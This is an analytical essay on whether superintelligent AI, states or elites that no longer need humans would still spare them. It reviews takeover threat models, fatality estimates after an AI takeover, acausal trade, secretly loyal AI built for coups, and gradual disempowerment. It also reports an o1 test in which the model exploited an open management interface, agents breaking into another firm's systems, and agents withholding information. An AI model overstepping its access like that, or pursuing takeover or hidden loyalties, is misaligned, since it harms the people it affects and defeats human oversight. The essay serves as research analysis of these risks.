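Suppose humans hold 1% of all wealth and machines hold the rest. Taking the humans' share would add about 1% to what the machines own. If the seizure frightened the machines into working and investing less, and this reduced their own wealth by more than about 1%, they would lose overall. As machines grew richer and the human share shrank, even less fear would be enough to make theft unprofitable. This is the best argument in the literature that progress could protect the weak without anyone caring about them.

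Robbing the weak often does not frighten the strong, though the argument assumes it does. Assadi cites the Bolsheviks, who between 1918 and 1921 nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and abolished private trade, and soon had to retreat. But the country was also in a civil war, so the effect of the policy is hard to isolate. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from people all over the economy, including those who grew the food. Taking it from a small, easily identified group that produces little may alarm nobody else.

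For centuries, legal systems have secured property for some people while denying it to others. Slaveholders enforced contracts with one another, and English common law gave husbands control of most of what their wives owned. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States, but under Andrew Jackson the government took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened costly wars. But white landowners had little reason to fear they would be next. The removal damaged the government's credibility with Native Americans much more than it weakened the property rights of the people the government represented.

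Even when the damage spreads, it may fall on people who did not cause it. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition arrested wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took all their assets. Foreigners who had lent money to an arrested merchant could not recover it, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. This is the kind of unravelling that Hanson describes, but it did not stop the Inquisition, which kept what it seized while merchants lost trade.

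Assadi recognises that his argument would fail in some conditions. A single AI system that surpassed everyone else would have no equals to frighten. Systems that could coordinate almost perfectly might not need property law, and machines might agree to respect one another's property but not that of humans. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%, and expects machines to enter the economy gradually, working with humans in the same organisations. Alliances would then include both. He thinks the danger would be greatest if a powerful and clearly separate society of machines met human society suddenly, as British settlers met the Tasmanians.

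For law to restrain AI systems, courts must also be able to find the one responsible and take something from it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that software can copy itself, merge with other software and vanish. They imagine 18 copies of a future chatbot and various other programs working to improve a home's internet connection. The work leads to the illegal use of a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which program was responsible. They propose a new kind of corporation, owned by humans and run by AI systems. It would hold the money and computing power the systems needed, and would need a digital certificate to take any legally valid action. A court could then fine the corporation, leaving the systems in charge with less to spend on their goals, but this would work only if they could not ignore the court.

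Property law would leave some people exposed even if everyone obeyed it. Hanson acknowledges that richer parties could outbid others for scarce things such as homes with a sea view. He thinks modest savings would let people's descendants survive, given high interest rates and secure property. But someone who owned nothing and could not earn a wage would have no property for the law to protect.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that being able to trade with the world economy is good, but that it would be far better if the world economy wanted above all to please you. Supporters of law tend to leave out this comparison. Hanson answers that guaranteeing such values in every future machine would take very strict controls, and that enforcing contracts is easier and safer, though he admits it would not work in every scenario.

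### Help as an investment

An indifferent actor can also have reason to help others if it gains more than the help costs. Suppose one country leads the world in AI, and sharing its AI services with other countries would cost it 10. Richer customers abroad would bring it 4. In return for the services, the other countries agree to safety rules that reduce the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost the leader 1,000, that reduction is worth another 10. The leader gains 14 at a cost of 10 without caring about anyone else, and it may also gain more stable neighbours.

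The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests partly on a bargain like this. Most countries gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons, and members with the means agreed to help others use nuclear technology peacefully. This help gave countries a reason to accept rules that the nuclear powers wanted.

Technology can also create customers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, cite research showing that phones in low-income countries can support people's livelihoods, education and health. A patient phone company could profit from that, since people with better livelihoods buy more. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's case for sharing is moral rather than commercial. They argue that everyone is entitled to benefit from advanced technology, on grounds such as human rights and the unfairness of letting so much depend on where a person is born.

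Self-interest can also favour keeping a technology secret. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The instrument could have saved many mothers and babies, but the family hid it for more than three generations to protect their business. They would have lost customers by sharing it and had little to gain from saving people elsewhere.

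Where self-interest does favour sharing, it directs help to different people than a concern for human rights would. A human-rights argument gives the strongest claim to the poorest, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that the claim seems to end once people's basic needs are met. A leader sharing benefits to win cooperation would offer the most to countries that could build dangerous systems themselves or obstruct its plans, however rich they were. It would have little self-interested reason to help the Sentinelese, who could do neither and buy nothing.

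The larger problem is that the leading country may find a way to prevent the disaster on its own. It would then gain nothing from other countries' acceptance of the rules, so its return on sharing would fall from 14 to 4, and an indifferent leader would stop sharing. By then the other countries may have abandoned their own AI programmes as part of the deal, and would have less to bargain with than when they signed.

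How much they lose then depends on the form the help took. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties. Once they knew how to make the belts, Volvo could not take that knowledge back. Similarly, a country that receives an AI model it can run on its own computers can keep using it, at least until the model is out of date. A country that uses the model over the internet can lose access in a day. If the leader is sharing only to win cooperation, it has a reason to offer access over the internet, because the threat of switching it off helps to keep the other countries cooperating.

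## Why an indifferent power might not spare others even at trivial cost

Trade, law and bargaining restrain an indifferent actor only while it would lose something by ignoring them. Once it would lose nothing, the weak can still hope to be spared because the actor would give up so little by sparing them. Some supporters of faster AI development argue, for example, that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large that it could find plenty of energy and materials elsewhere.

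### The sunlight argument

Yudkowsky wrote the MIRI essay on sunlight to answer people who think a superintelligence would spare Earth because Earth needs so little of the Sun's light. He expects a superintelligence to surround the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere, so Earth would stay in daylight only if the machine left a gap. Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the light. The same share of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18. Arnault could spend that without noticing, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect him to send it to a stranger.

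The accounting used earlier gives the same answer. Suppose the machine gains a tiny *G* from taking Earth's light and nobody can punish it for doing so, so *C* is zero. The harm *H* is eight billion deaths, but an indifferent machine gives it a weight *k* of zero. Any *G* above zero is then enough reason to take the light. As the machine grows, *G* becomes a smaller share of what it has but never reaches zero. Diminishing returns don't change this, since a machine at 99.9999% of a bounded utility function's limit would still gain slightly from the extra light.

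Yudkowsky says this argument refutes only one claim, that the size of the solar system would protect humans from machines that do not care about them. He argues separately that the machines will not care. He also says he isn't accusing Arnault of never having done any good. If Arnault wanted to spend $77 on something, he would. A machine that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food in fields would take at least a hundred times as much, which is still a small fraction of that sunlight.

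The comparison with Arnault is a little unfair, because so many strangers could make the same request. Sending $77 to everyone alive would cost him more than $600 billion, over three times what he has. A superintelligence would have only one Earth to spare, and the people on it would have built the machine, so humanity is a much less arbitrary cause than a stranger asking for $77. That difference matters only if the machine has some concern for others.

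Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, return to the point in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the entry *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they note that hardly anyone keeps a pile of 41 stones at home or feeds the nearest anthill, though both would be easy. A rich actor could do countless things with almost none of its resources, so the ease of doing one of them is a poor reason to expect it. They add that leaving a gap in the solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would take more than giving up that light. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth is would orbit faster, so the gap would have to move through the swarm to stay in line with Earth, and heat from the panels could cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

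All this assumes that the machine wants as much energy as it can get. Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting this is commercial. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, it would count that as a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason through difficult problems, had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. When the program failed to start, o1 scanned the network, found a management interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. METR (August 2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that in July 2026 agents OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems while pursuing their task.

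Such cases are good evidence that training on hard tasks produces persistence. They are much weaker evidence about concern for humans, because a persistent system could also care slightly about them, just as a person who won't stop working at midnight may be fond of the neighbours.

### Growth that begins on Earth

Humans could be in danger before a superintelligence finished a Dyson sphere, because its first factories and computers would be on Earth and would need the same land, water and air as everyone else. The supplement suggests that it might use the oceans to cool its computers and boil them off. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* that climate damage from very rapid industrial growth is a likelier and more important danger than the loss of sunlight.

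Soares argues in his post that an AI completely indifferent to humans would not have to choose between mining asteroids and using Earth. It would compare the energy in Earth's living things with the energy needed to collect it, and if the first were larger, it would take the living things as well as the asteroids. This is the *C* and *G* comparison again, with only fuel and machinery counted against interfering. By his rough recollection, burning everything alive on a square metre of land gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. If so, burning all life on land would provide a one-time gain of ten days' sunlight, or about 3% of the first year's supply. Christiano calls that a rounding error compared with what the AI would lose by slowing down to keep the planet habitable.

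Because the universe is expanding, a machine that sets off later can reach fewer galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate that about four billion are still reachable. The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares depends on using that figure to compare what humans need with what the machine would lose by waiting.

### How little concern might be enough

Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for people would probably kill them, but he guesses that it would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by doing so. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by a month or so. If the gain is that small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the gain. Humanity's yearly output is around $100 trillion, and a trillionth of that is $100. People spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, treating fictional characters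 well, and honouring gods they don't believe in.

This does not reassure Christiano. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and thought wars between AI systems or threats made by fairly weak ones were likelier causes than indifference. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, supported him in the same discussion, pointing out that even guarding humans closely enough that they could never become a threat would take a negligible part of an advanced AI's resources. He also thought honesty required distinguishing an AI that kills people from one that only takes control of the universe's resources, since most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who owns distant galaxies. Soares answered that his post was about an AI with zero concern for humans and did not try to settle how likely such an AI was. The two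 sides therefore agree that an indifferent AI would not give up even a small amount of resources for humans' sake, but disagree about whether a misaligned AI would be indifferent.

Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the risks from misaligned AI, published Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in 2025. Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AI systems have already taken over, and he estimates that sheltering people through the industrial expansion would delay it by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. That would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach.

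He thinks it about 85% likely that the machines would have at least a small motive, whether their own or somebody else's, to keep people alive. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive would fail to protect people, because the machines might be impatient, locked in a race with other machines, or never get round to it. He notes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources and are unconnected with the rest of their work. He also gives a 30% chance of a much larger motive, which slightly improves the odds of survival. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial growth would kill a large fraction of humanity, and a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

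After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from machines that actively wanted people dead, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. These are guesses from notes he describes as low-effort, but they show that someone can fully accept the argument from tiny concern and still expect four billion deaths. Even in the outcomes where people survive, humans have lost control of their future.

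### A share of everything, or a number of stars

Someone with $170 billion can easily spend $77 on a cause they like a little. Whether an owner of galaxies would be similarly generous depends on what "a little" means, and readers of Greenblatt's notes pressed him on this. One of them proposed weights for a machine with slight concern for people. Killing a person counts as a loss of 1, the machine's own use of a star is worth 1,000, and humans' use of a star is worth only 10. The machine would therefore never give humans stars for their own projects, but killing all eight billion people would be as great a loss as the gain from eight million stars.

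If the machine's utility is linear, the weights in the table do not support the reader's conclusion that such a machine would slow its growth to spare people while giving them nothing beyond what they needed. The table compares several things the machine might give up, counting a person's death as 1 and a star as 1,000. Four billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each contain 400 billion billion stars, so even a billionth of them is 400 billion.

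| What the machine gives up | Cost in stars | Weight per person needed to justify it | Is a weight of 1 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's share of the Sun's light | less than a billionth | almost zero | Yes |
| The whole solar system | 1 | about a ten-millionth | Yes |
| A trillionth of everything | 400 million | 50 | No |
| A billionth of everything | 400 billion | 50,000 | No |

A machine with these weights would leave humans the Sun if doing so did not slow it down. But if a year's delay meant losing a billionth of everything, the machine would accept a delay of only about ten minutes, which would lose it eight million stars. Greenblatt believes that a year's delay would lose well under a billionth, but the loss would have to be 50,000 times smaller than a billionth before a weight of 1 justified the delay. The sunlight in Yudkowsky's example is therefore by far the smallest sacrifice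 that humans would need from the machine, and its concern for them would be tested mainly in the first months.

Now suppose that the machine has logarithmic utility. Losing a billionth of everything it has would lower its utility by about 1.4 billionths of what it would gain from a doubling. If it would give up a millionth of a doubling to save humanity, it would accept the delay, even if the loss were nearly 700 times larger. The two machines face the same physical facts, and their concern for humanity sounds equally slight, but they choose differently because this one measures its loss against everything it has, while the other counts the stars it would lose.

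In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt explained that by slight caring he means a willingness to spend something like a billionth of one's resources, however many stars that is. Another reader objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents does not devote 1% of the shopping to apples, but just eats peaches. In the same way, the reader argued, an AI that slightly liked having humans around would use every galaxy for whatever it liked best. Greenblatt replied that people are often not like this, and that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

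He is probably right about people, but it is unclear how far this applies to machines. People often refuse to kill as a rule of conduct, and such a rule does not weaken as the reward grows. An AI trained on human writing might learn such rules. But an AI that judged its actions only by how the universe ended up would have no reason to prefer the people who already existed to whatever it could build from the same matter. Forethought also suggests that actors with linear wants, who value each additional star as much as the last, may end up with most of the resources. This counts against the hopeful view, because a machine with such wants would be the least willing to wait.

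Sparing humans would also compete with other causes. A machine that gave a billionth of its resources to each cause it slightly favoured could support at most a billion of them, and supporting that many would leave nothing for its main goals. Humans would therefore need to rank near the top of its list of causes. That seems plausible for the species that made the machine, although the list might be much longer than any human could imagine.

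### Why the first months could cost more

Greenblatt's figure of a billionth applies to a patient machine with no rivals. It would be a poor guide if the machine were impatient or had rivals, and each of these is most likely at the beginning.

Delay is a far greater loss to an impatient machine. If a machine valued results 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08% of everything it hoped to achieve, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt counts a motive as large when a machine would give up over a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive, and a thousandth would only just cover a month's delay. He adds that impatience also makes machines less dangerous in one way, because it gives them less reason to attempt a takeover whose benefits arrive late and more reason to accept a deal with humans now.

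Rivalry has a similar effect. Suppose two AI systems each double their factories every month, and one stops for a month to move people into shelters. It restarts at half the size of the other. The two together lose almost nothing in the long run, but the one that paused may lose everything. Christiano thinks such rivalry is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

However, if a machine could go from its first factories to spacecraft within days, a pause to protect people would be correspondingly short. Christiano thinks the very fast growth that MIRI's writers expect would imply a delay of hours or days. Greenblatt suggests that the machine could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause only long enough to move people into them, and then continue. He estimates that keeping Earth itself intact, by moving most of the growth into space, would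 cause a longer delay of under three years and probably under one.

These options show that a tiny concern for people might protect little beyond their lives. Saving people's bodies takes fewer resources than saving their planet, and scanning their brains to run them as software would take fewer still, around a trillionth of all resources by Greenblatt's estimate. A machine that cared just enough to provide shelters might boil the oceans once everybody was inside. The people would survive, but the machine would still have harmed them in the sense used here, by taking what they had and directing how they lived.

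### Where a little concern could come from

Most of the debate concerns two possible reasons a machine might spare humans. It might care about them itself, or someone else might care about them and pay it to spare them.

The first possibility depends mostly on training. Companies train language models to predict huge amounts of human writing, which is full of people who care about strangers, animals and vanished cultures. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares the concern for humanity that this training might give an AI with how people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Hardly anyone would want to let it die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. The post predicts that such an AI would keep humanity alive in comfort, with a tiny share of the universe's resources, but permanently without the means to become its equal.

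Soares disagrees. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that kindness evolved because it helped some of our ancestors to have descendants, and that many details of the form it took could easily have been different. A very different mind would fill in those details in its own way, and we might not recognize the result as kindness. Soares also points out that power corrupts people, and that some other kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had thought to guard against. The AI's *k* would then fall just as it became most able to do harm.

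A fair reply is that companies train AI systems on data written by people and select the ones people find helpful and pleasant. This should make human-like concern more common among these systems than among all possible minds. Greenblatt expects a small preference for respecting existing intelligent beings to appear by default, without much more effort than commercial success requires. Humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know of, have this preference. A single example is weak evidence, but it is hard to see how anyone could be 99% sure that machines would lack the preference.

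Trade with distant agents is the stranger possibility. A machine spreading through space might eventually meet an alien civilisation that would pay to find humans alive. Some philosophers and AI researchers also believe in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would want and act as if they had made a bargain. In Christiano's example, humans who succeeded in controlling their AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. A victorious AI would then have a reason to be kind, in case it was inside such a simulation.

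Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60% of his hope to trade and 40% to the machines' own concern. Trade would give the machine an incentive to spare humans even if its *k* were zero. This would work only if the machine believes in such trades, somebody cares enough about humans to offer something in return for their survival, and nobody offers more for a different outcome. One reader of the notes put the chance of concern from training at about 1%, trade with humans in other possible histories at 1%, and trade with aliens at 5% to 10%.

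In the same discussion, Greenblatt later gave his own figures, slightly less hopeful than before. He thought it about 35% likely that AIs would care enough on their own to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He put the chance that trade would supply the motive at 75%, assuming that the AIs cared about acausal trade and that nobody outbid the humans' distant benefactors. The chance of at least one motive would be about 84% if the two were independent, but he acknowledges that they are not. If kindness to weak strangers is rare among intelligent minds, both the AIs and the benefactors are less likely to have it.

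### Concern for humans as they are

A power could have preferences about humans without wanting the people now alive to get what they want. Soares observes that now that cars do the work of horses, the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. Those people also decide which horses to breed, and for what purpose. He makes a similar point about conservationists, who with enough power might end the suffering of wild animals and arrange everything to suit their own taste. An AI that treated humanity that way might replace today's people with an improved copy of humanity.

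The way to satisfy a preference that uses the fewest resources can be a bad one. A plush toy satisfies some of the desire for a pet. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought that an AI with a trace of regard for humans would be much more likely to run crude simulated people who praised its work all day than to look after real ones. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its writer allows that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and Internet archives, with machines acting as the first adults.

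Trade might not protect humans either, because a buyer who wanted to study them might prefer a stored scan to a living population that kept changing. Scans would also appeal to more kinds of buyer, since a buyer could always use them to make new people. Humans can count on trade only if some buyer cares about their wishes and is willing to outbid those who want scans.

Greenblatt answers that kindness usually involves asking. If humans met aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, he doubts that humans would do anything the aliens considered as bad as death, even if the planet's matter would be useful. One commenter replied with a planet of conscious beings who believe their highest destiny is to build a machine that will turn them and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them, by force if necessary, and would think of it as rescue. Human concern evidently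 includes some respect for what others want and some insistence on what is good for them. An AI might insist on what is good for humans without respecting what they want, and humans would find that hard to distinguish from conquest.

### How AI systems behave in giving games

Current AI systems are not superintelligent, but researchers can test whether their training has left any sign of generosity. The simplest test is the dictator game, a small-scale version of a strong actor facing a weak one. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another. Because the receiver has no say and cannot retaliate, experimenters treat a gift as a sign of fairness or concern.

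*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asked a model to divide $100 with another player and answer only with a number. It compared two instructions that were identical except that one called the model a "generous" decision maker and the other a "selfish" one. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) ran the game on a range of models with task descriptions taken from human experiments, and reported that small changes in wording significantly affected their decisions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered stakes of $5 to $15 and prompted models to feel sad. Models that reason before they answer gave more when sad, as people do, while the others responded less consistently.

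The model gave more when told to feel sad, which fits the idea that models learn human habits of giving from human writing, since a mind picked at random would have no reason to respond that way. But the money is imaginary, so the model gives up nothing, and a system that has learned how a fair person answers can give that answer without being fair. The sensitivity to wording is a greater problem for the hopeful view. A stable concern for other people's welfare should not depend on an adjective that whoever writes the instructions can change.

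Results from games with several players are less reassuring. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much of an allowance to put in a shared pot that benefits everyone. Human groups usually contribute a good deal at first, then less as they notice others holding back. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that ten of eleven language models did not reproduce this decline. When people can pay to punish those who contribute little, contributions tend to rise. Among the models, contributions fell in four of the nine cases where the researchers could make the comparison, in one case by more than half of the allowance. Two of the eleven models never bought punishment, and their contributions did not change. The median model bought it in 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on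 it. A model's choices in the dictator game may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves when it can penalise others.

The experiment closest to the question of trivial cost is in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026). Several AI agents worked on tasks that needed information held by other agents. An agent neither lost nor gained anything by sending information, and all were told to maximise the group's total revenue. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible result, while others stayed below 20% in identical conditions, partly because agents withheld information or sent it late. Many agents therefore failed to help even though they had nothing to lose and their instructions gave them a reason not to be indifferent. More capable models were not reliably more helpful.

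## Whether the powerful still serve people they no longer need

A human ruler is more likely than a machine to care at least a little about everyone else. But rulers and owners have also looked after the public because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The public could win concessions by withholding its labor, taxes or service. If machines could do all of this work, the public would lose that leverage and might also lose the concessions.

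Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies invest in people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools and roads partly because educated, mobile citizens pay more tax. Technology companies offer huge salaries, free meals and laundry service because a good engineer could go to a competitor.

The same applies to soldiers. Drago and Laine cite an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Once smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread, and economic inequality fell. Robot soldiers could concentrate power again, and more than bronze did, because a Bronze Age king still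 had to keep his charioteers loyal.

Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries. Liberal ideas spread, growth made it affordable to help the poor, and free, educated people made a state richer and stronger. These correspond to concern, ability and incentive. They expect AI to increase ability enormously, to affect concern in complicated ways, and to remove most of the incentive.

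They expect automation to start in large companies that do office work. An AI system that did a junior analyst's job for $10,000 a year would cost a firm at least 80% less than the analyst. At first the firm might hire fewer graduates. After a bad quarter it would lay off junior staff, and as the systems improved it would replace managers too, because competitors that did so would have lower costs. Regulation, unions and sceptical bosses could slow this down, and manual workers would keep their jobs until robots improved.

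Governments would then collect less tax from wages and more from companies that sell or use AI. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. As that share rose, a government would have less to gain from its citizens' skills. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but Drago and Laine reply that this demand would not fund the teachers, because the state would gain little by educating people who would never pay tax, and parents without wages could not afford fees.

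When a state no longer needs people's work, whether it helps them can depend on how much it cares about them. Suppose that schooling a child costs a state 100, is worth 300 to the child, and later brings the state 110 in tax. Even an indifferent state would pay for the school. If automation cuts the tax to 10, the state loses 90 on each child. A state that weighs the child's welfare at a tenth of its own counts the benefit as 30, which is less than the loss, so it closes the school.

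Suppose that this state has logarithmic utility and that the school still costs 100. Once the state is more than three times as rich, it will reopen the school, because a loss of 90 then matters less to it than the child's benefit. Until then the school stays closed, because the tax has gone and the new wealth has not yet arrived. The indifferent state never reopens the school, however rich it becomes.

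### What governments do with oil money

Some governments already raise most of their revenue without the work of most of their people. Economists call these rentier states. Many of them suffer from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine argue that AI would resemble oil because it needs a lot of capital, a few organisations control it, and it could fund a government without the help of most of the population.

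Some theorists expect the rulers of such a government to pacify the public with generous welfare, while others expect them to keep the money and neglect everyone else. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, found examples of both. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same natural resource income per person, slightly above $8,000. Each country had a single autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

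Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power and then to enrich themselves, so they share more when they fear a revolt. They think this explains the welfare states of most Gulf monarchies, and of Oman in particular. If so, Oman is evidence that leverage matters, because the sultan needed his people's consent. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect almost any plot and use drones to put down an uprising. They add that a ruler who shared wealth out of fear could go back to repression later.

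Norway is harder to explain in this way. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and the country ranks second on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Drago and Laine credit good government, quoting the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who pointed out that when Norway found oil it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, little corruption and an active press. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom they also cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

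Some figures in The Intelligence Curse weaken a simple version of its analogy with the resource curse. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining, yet nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. The share of revenue from resources cannot explain why Congo is so much poorer than Norway. Congo has suffered from war, political upheaval and authoritarian rule, which can also make people poor in countries without minerals, so some of what economists attribute to the resource curse may be the effect of bad government.

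Norway does not show that a rich democracy would look after people it could do without, because its government still needs Norwegians to run the hospitals, the oil platforms and the army, and gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Rulers of oil states also know the oil will run out one day, which gives them a reason to train people for other work, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. A state living on AI would lack that reason, because AI would not run out.

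### Seizing power without supporters

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fire, officials to carry out orders and workers to turn up. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI systems could replace all of these people. A small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power in an established democracy.

The most direct way would be to make the machines obey the leader. In one scenario, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

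The head of an AI company could also order the systems that had replaced its engineers to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, including any that an army later bought. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. Alternatively, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons or break into other people's robots. They might not have to defeat a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out.

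After an ordinary coup, the new ruler has to keep rewarding the officers and officials who made it possible, but after an AI-enabled coup, he could replace even his closest allies with machines. Those allies would lose their leverage once the coup succeeded, which gives them a selfish reason not to help.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits for secret loyalties, several independent suppliers of military AI, and a rule that no single person may direct enough of it to stage a coup. They hope most powerful people will see that they are more likely to be victims of such a coup than to lead it. This argument resembles Bostrom and colleagues' insurance argument for sharing, and it is just as weak against somebody who is confident of winning.

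### Losing influence without a coup

Large projects have always required the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that AI would let a small group do as much without convincing so many people that the work was acceptable.

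She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which in 2029 builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of being overtaken by China, puts all American AI development under a council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a competitor 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models predict economic collapse if the president goes ahead, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the US economy has tripled, other countries have stagnated, and Apex's executives get the decisions they want because everyone else relies on their systems for advice.

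The executives could seize control openly but do not need to. They have become too rich to restrain, and the public cannot tell what is going on, because its news and its AI advisers come from the same few companies. Hadshar does not think this is inevitable. Competition might keep many companies at a similar level, consumers might have access to AI nearly as good as the best, and governments could use AI to become more open.

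Institutions could stop serving people without anyone wanting that outcome, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, a paper about what they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a firm might replace its staff to cut costs, a studio might make films with AI because audiences like them, and a finance ministry might listen most to the companies that pay most of the tax. Each decision would make sense to whoever made it but leave the public with a little less influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a longer version of the paper, adds that this could happen without any single great advance in AI.

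The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This matters because if progress stopped while some essential jobs still needed people, those people could go on strike, and their leverage might be greater than ever. Everyone else would have to hope that the strikers made demands for them too.

Another objection is that AI could become too powerful for anybody to own. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* argued that systems able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous, and that current methods would produce machines nobody could control. In that case, the executives of a company like Apex would be in as much danger as everyone else from the indifferent machine that Yudkowsky fears.

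### Whether a tiny share would be enough

The strongest reply is that people could be very well off even with a tiny share of total wealth. Scott Alexander makes this case in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten addressed to well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that they must get rich soon or join a "permanent underclass". He argues that advanced AI will most likely lead either to extinction or to plenty for everyone, and that a few people capture everything in only a narrow range of futures. Even then, he jokes, the worst case is owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

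Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* calculates that if the economy grew a hundredfold, people without savings could live as well as they do today on 1% of the total. If it grew a millionfold, they would need only 0.0001%. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Anyone with $25,000 in the stock market would have $2.5 million after hundredfold growth if their shares grew as fast as the economy.

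The model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) can be used to check how quickly growth would make up for lost wages. In the model, AI replaces all workers at once, and their wages go to whoever controls the AI. In the basic version, control is proportional to wealth. The model assumes that labour earns 64% of all income before AI replaces workers and that productivity grows by 30% a year afterwards.

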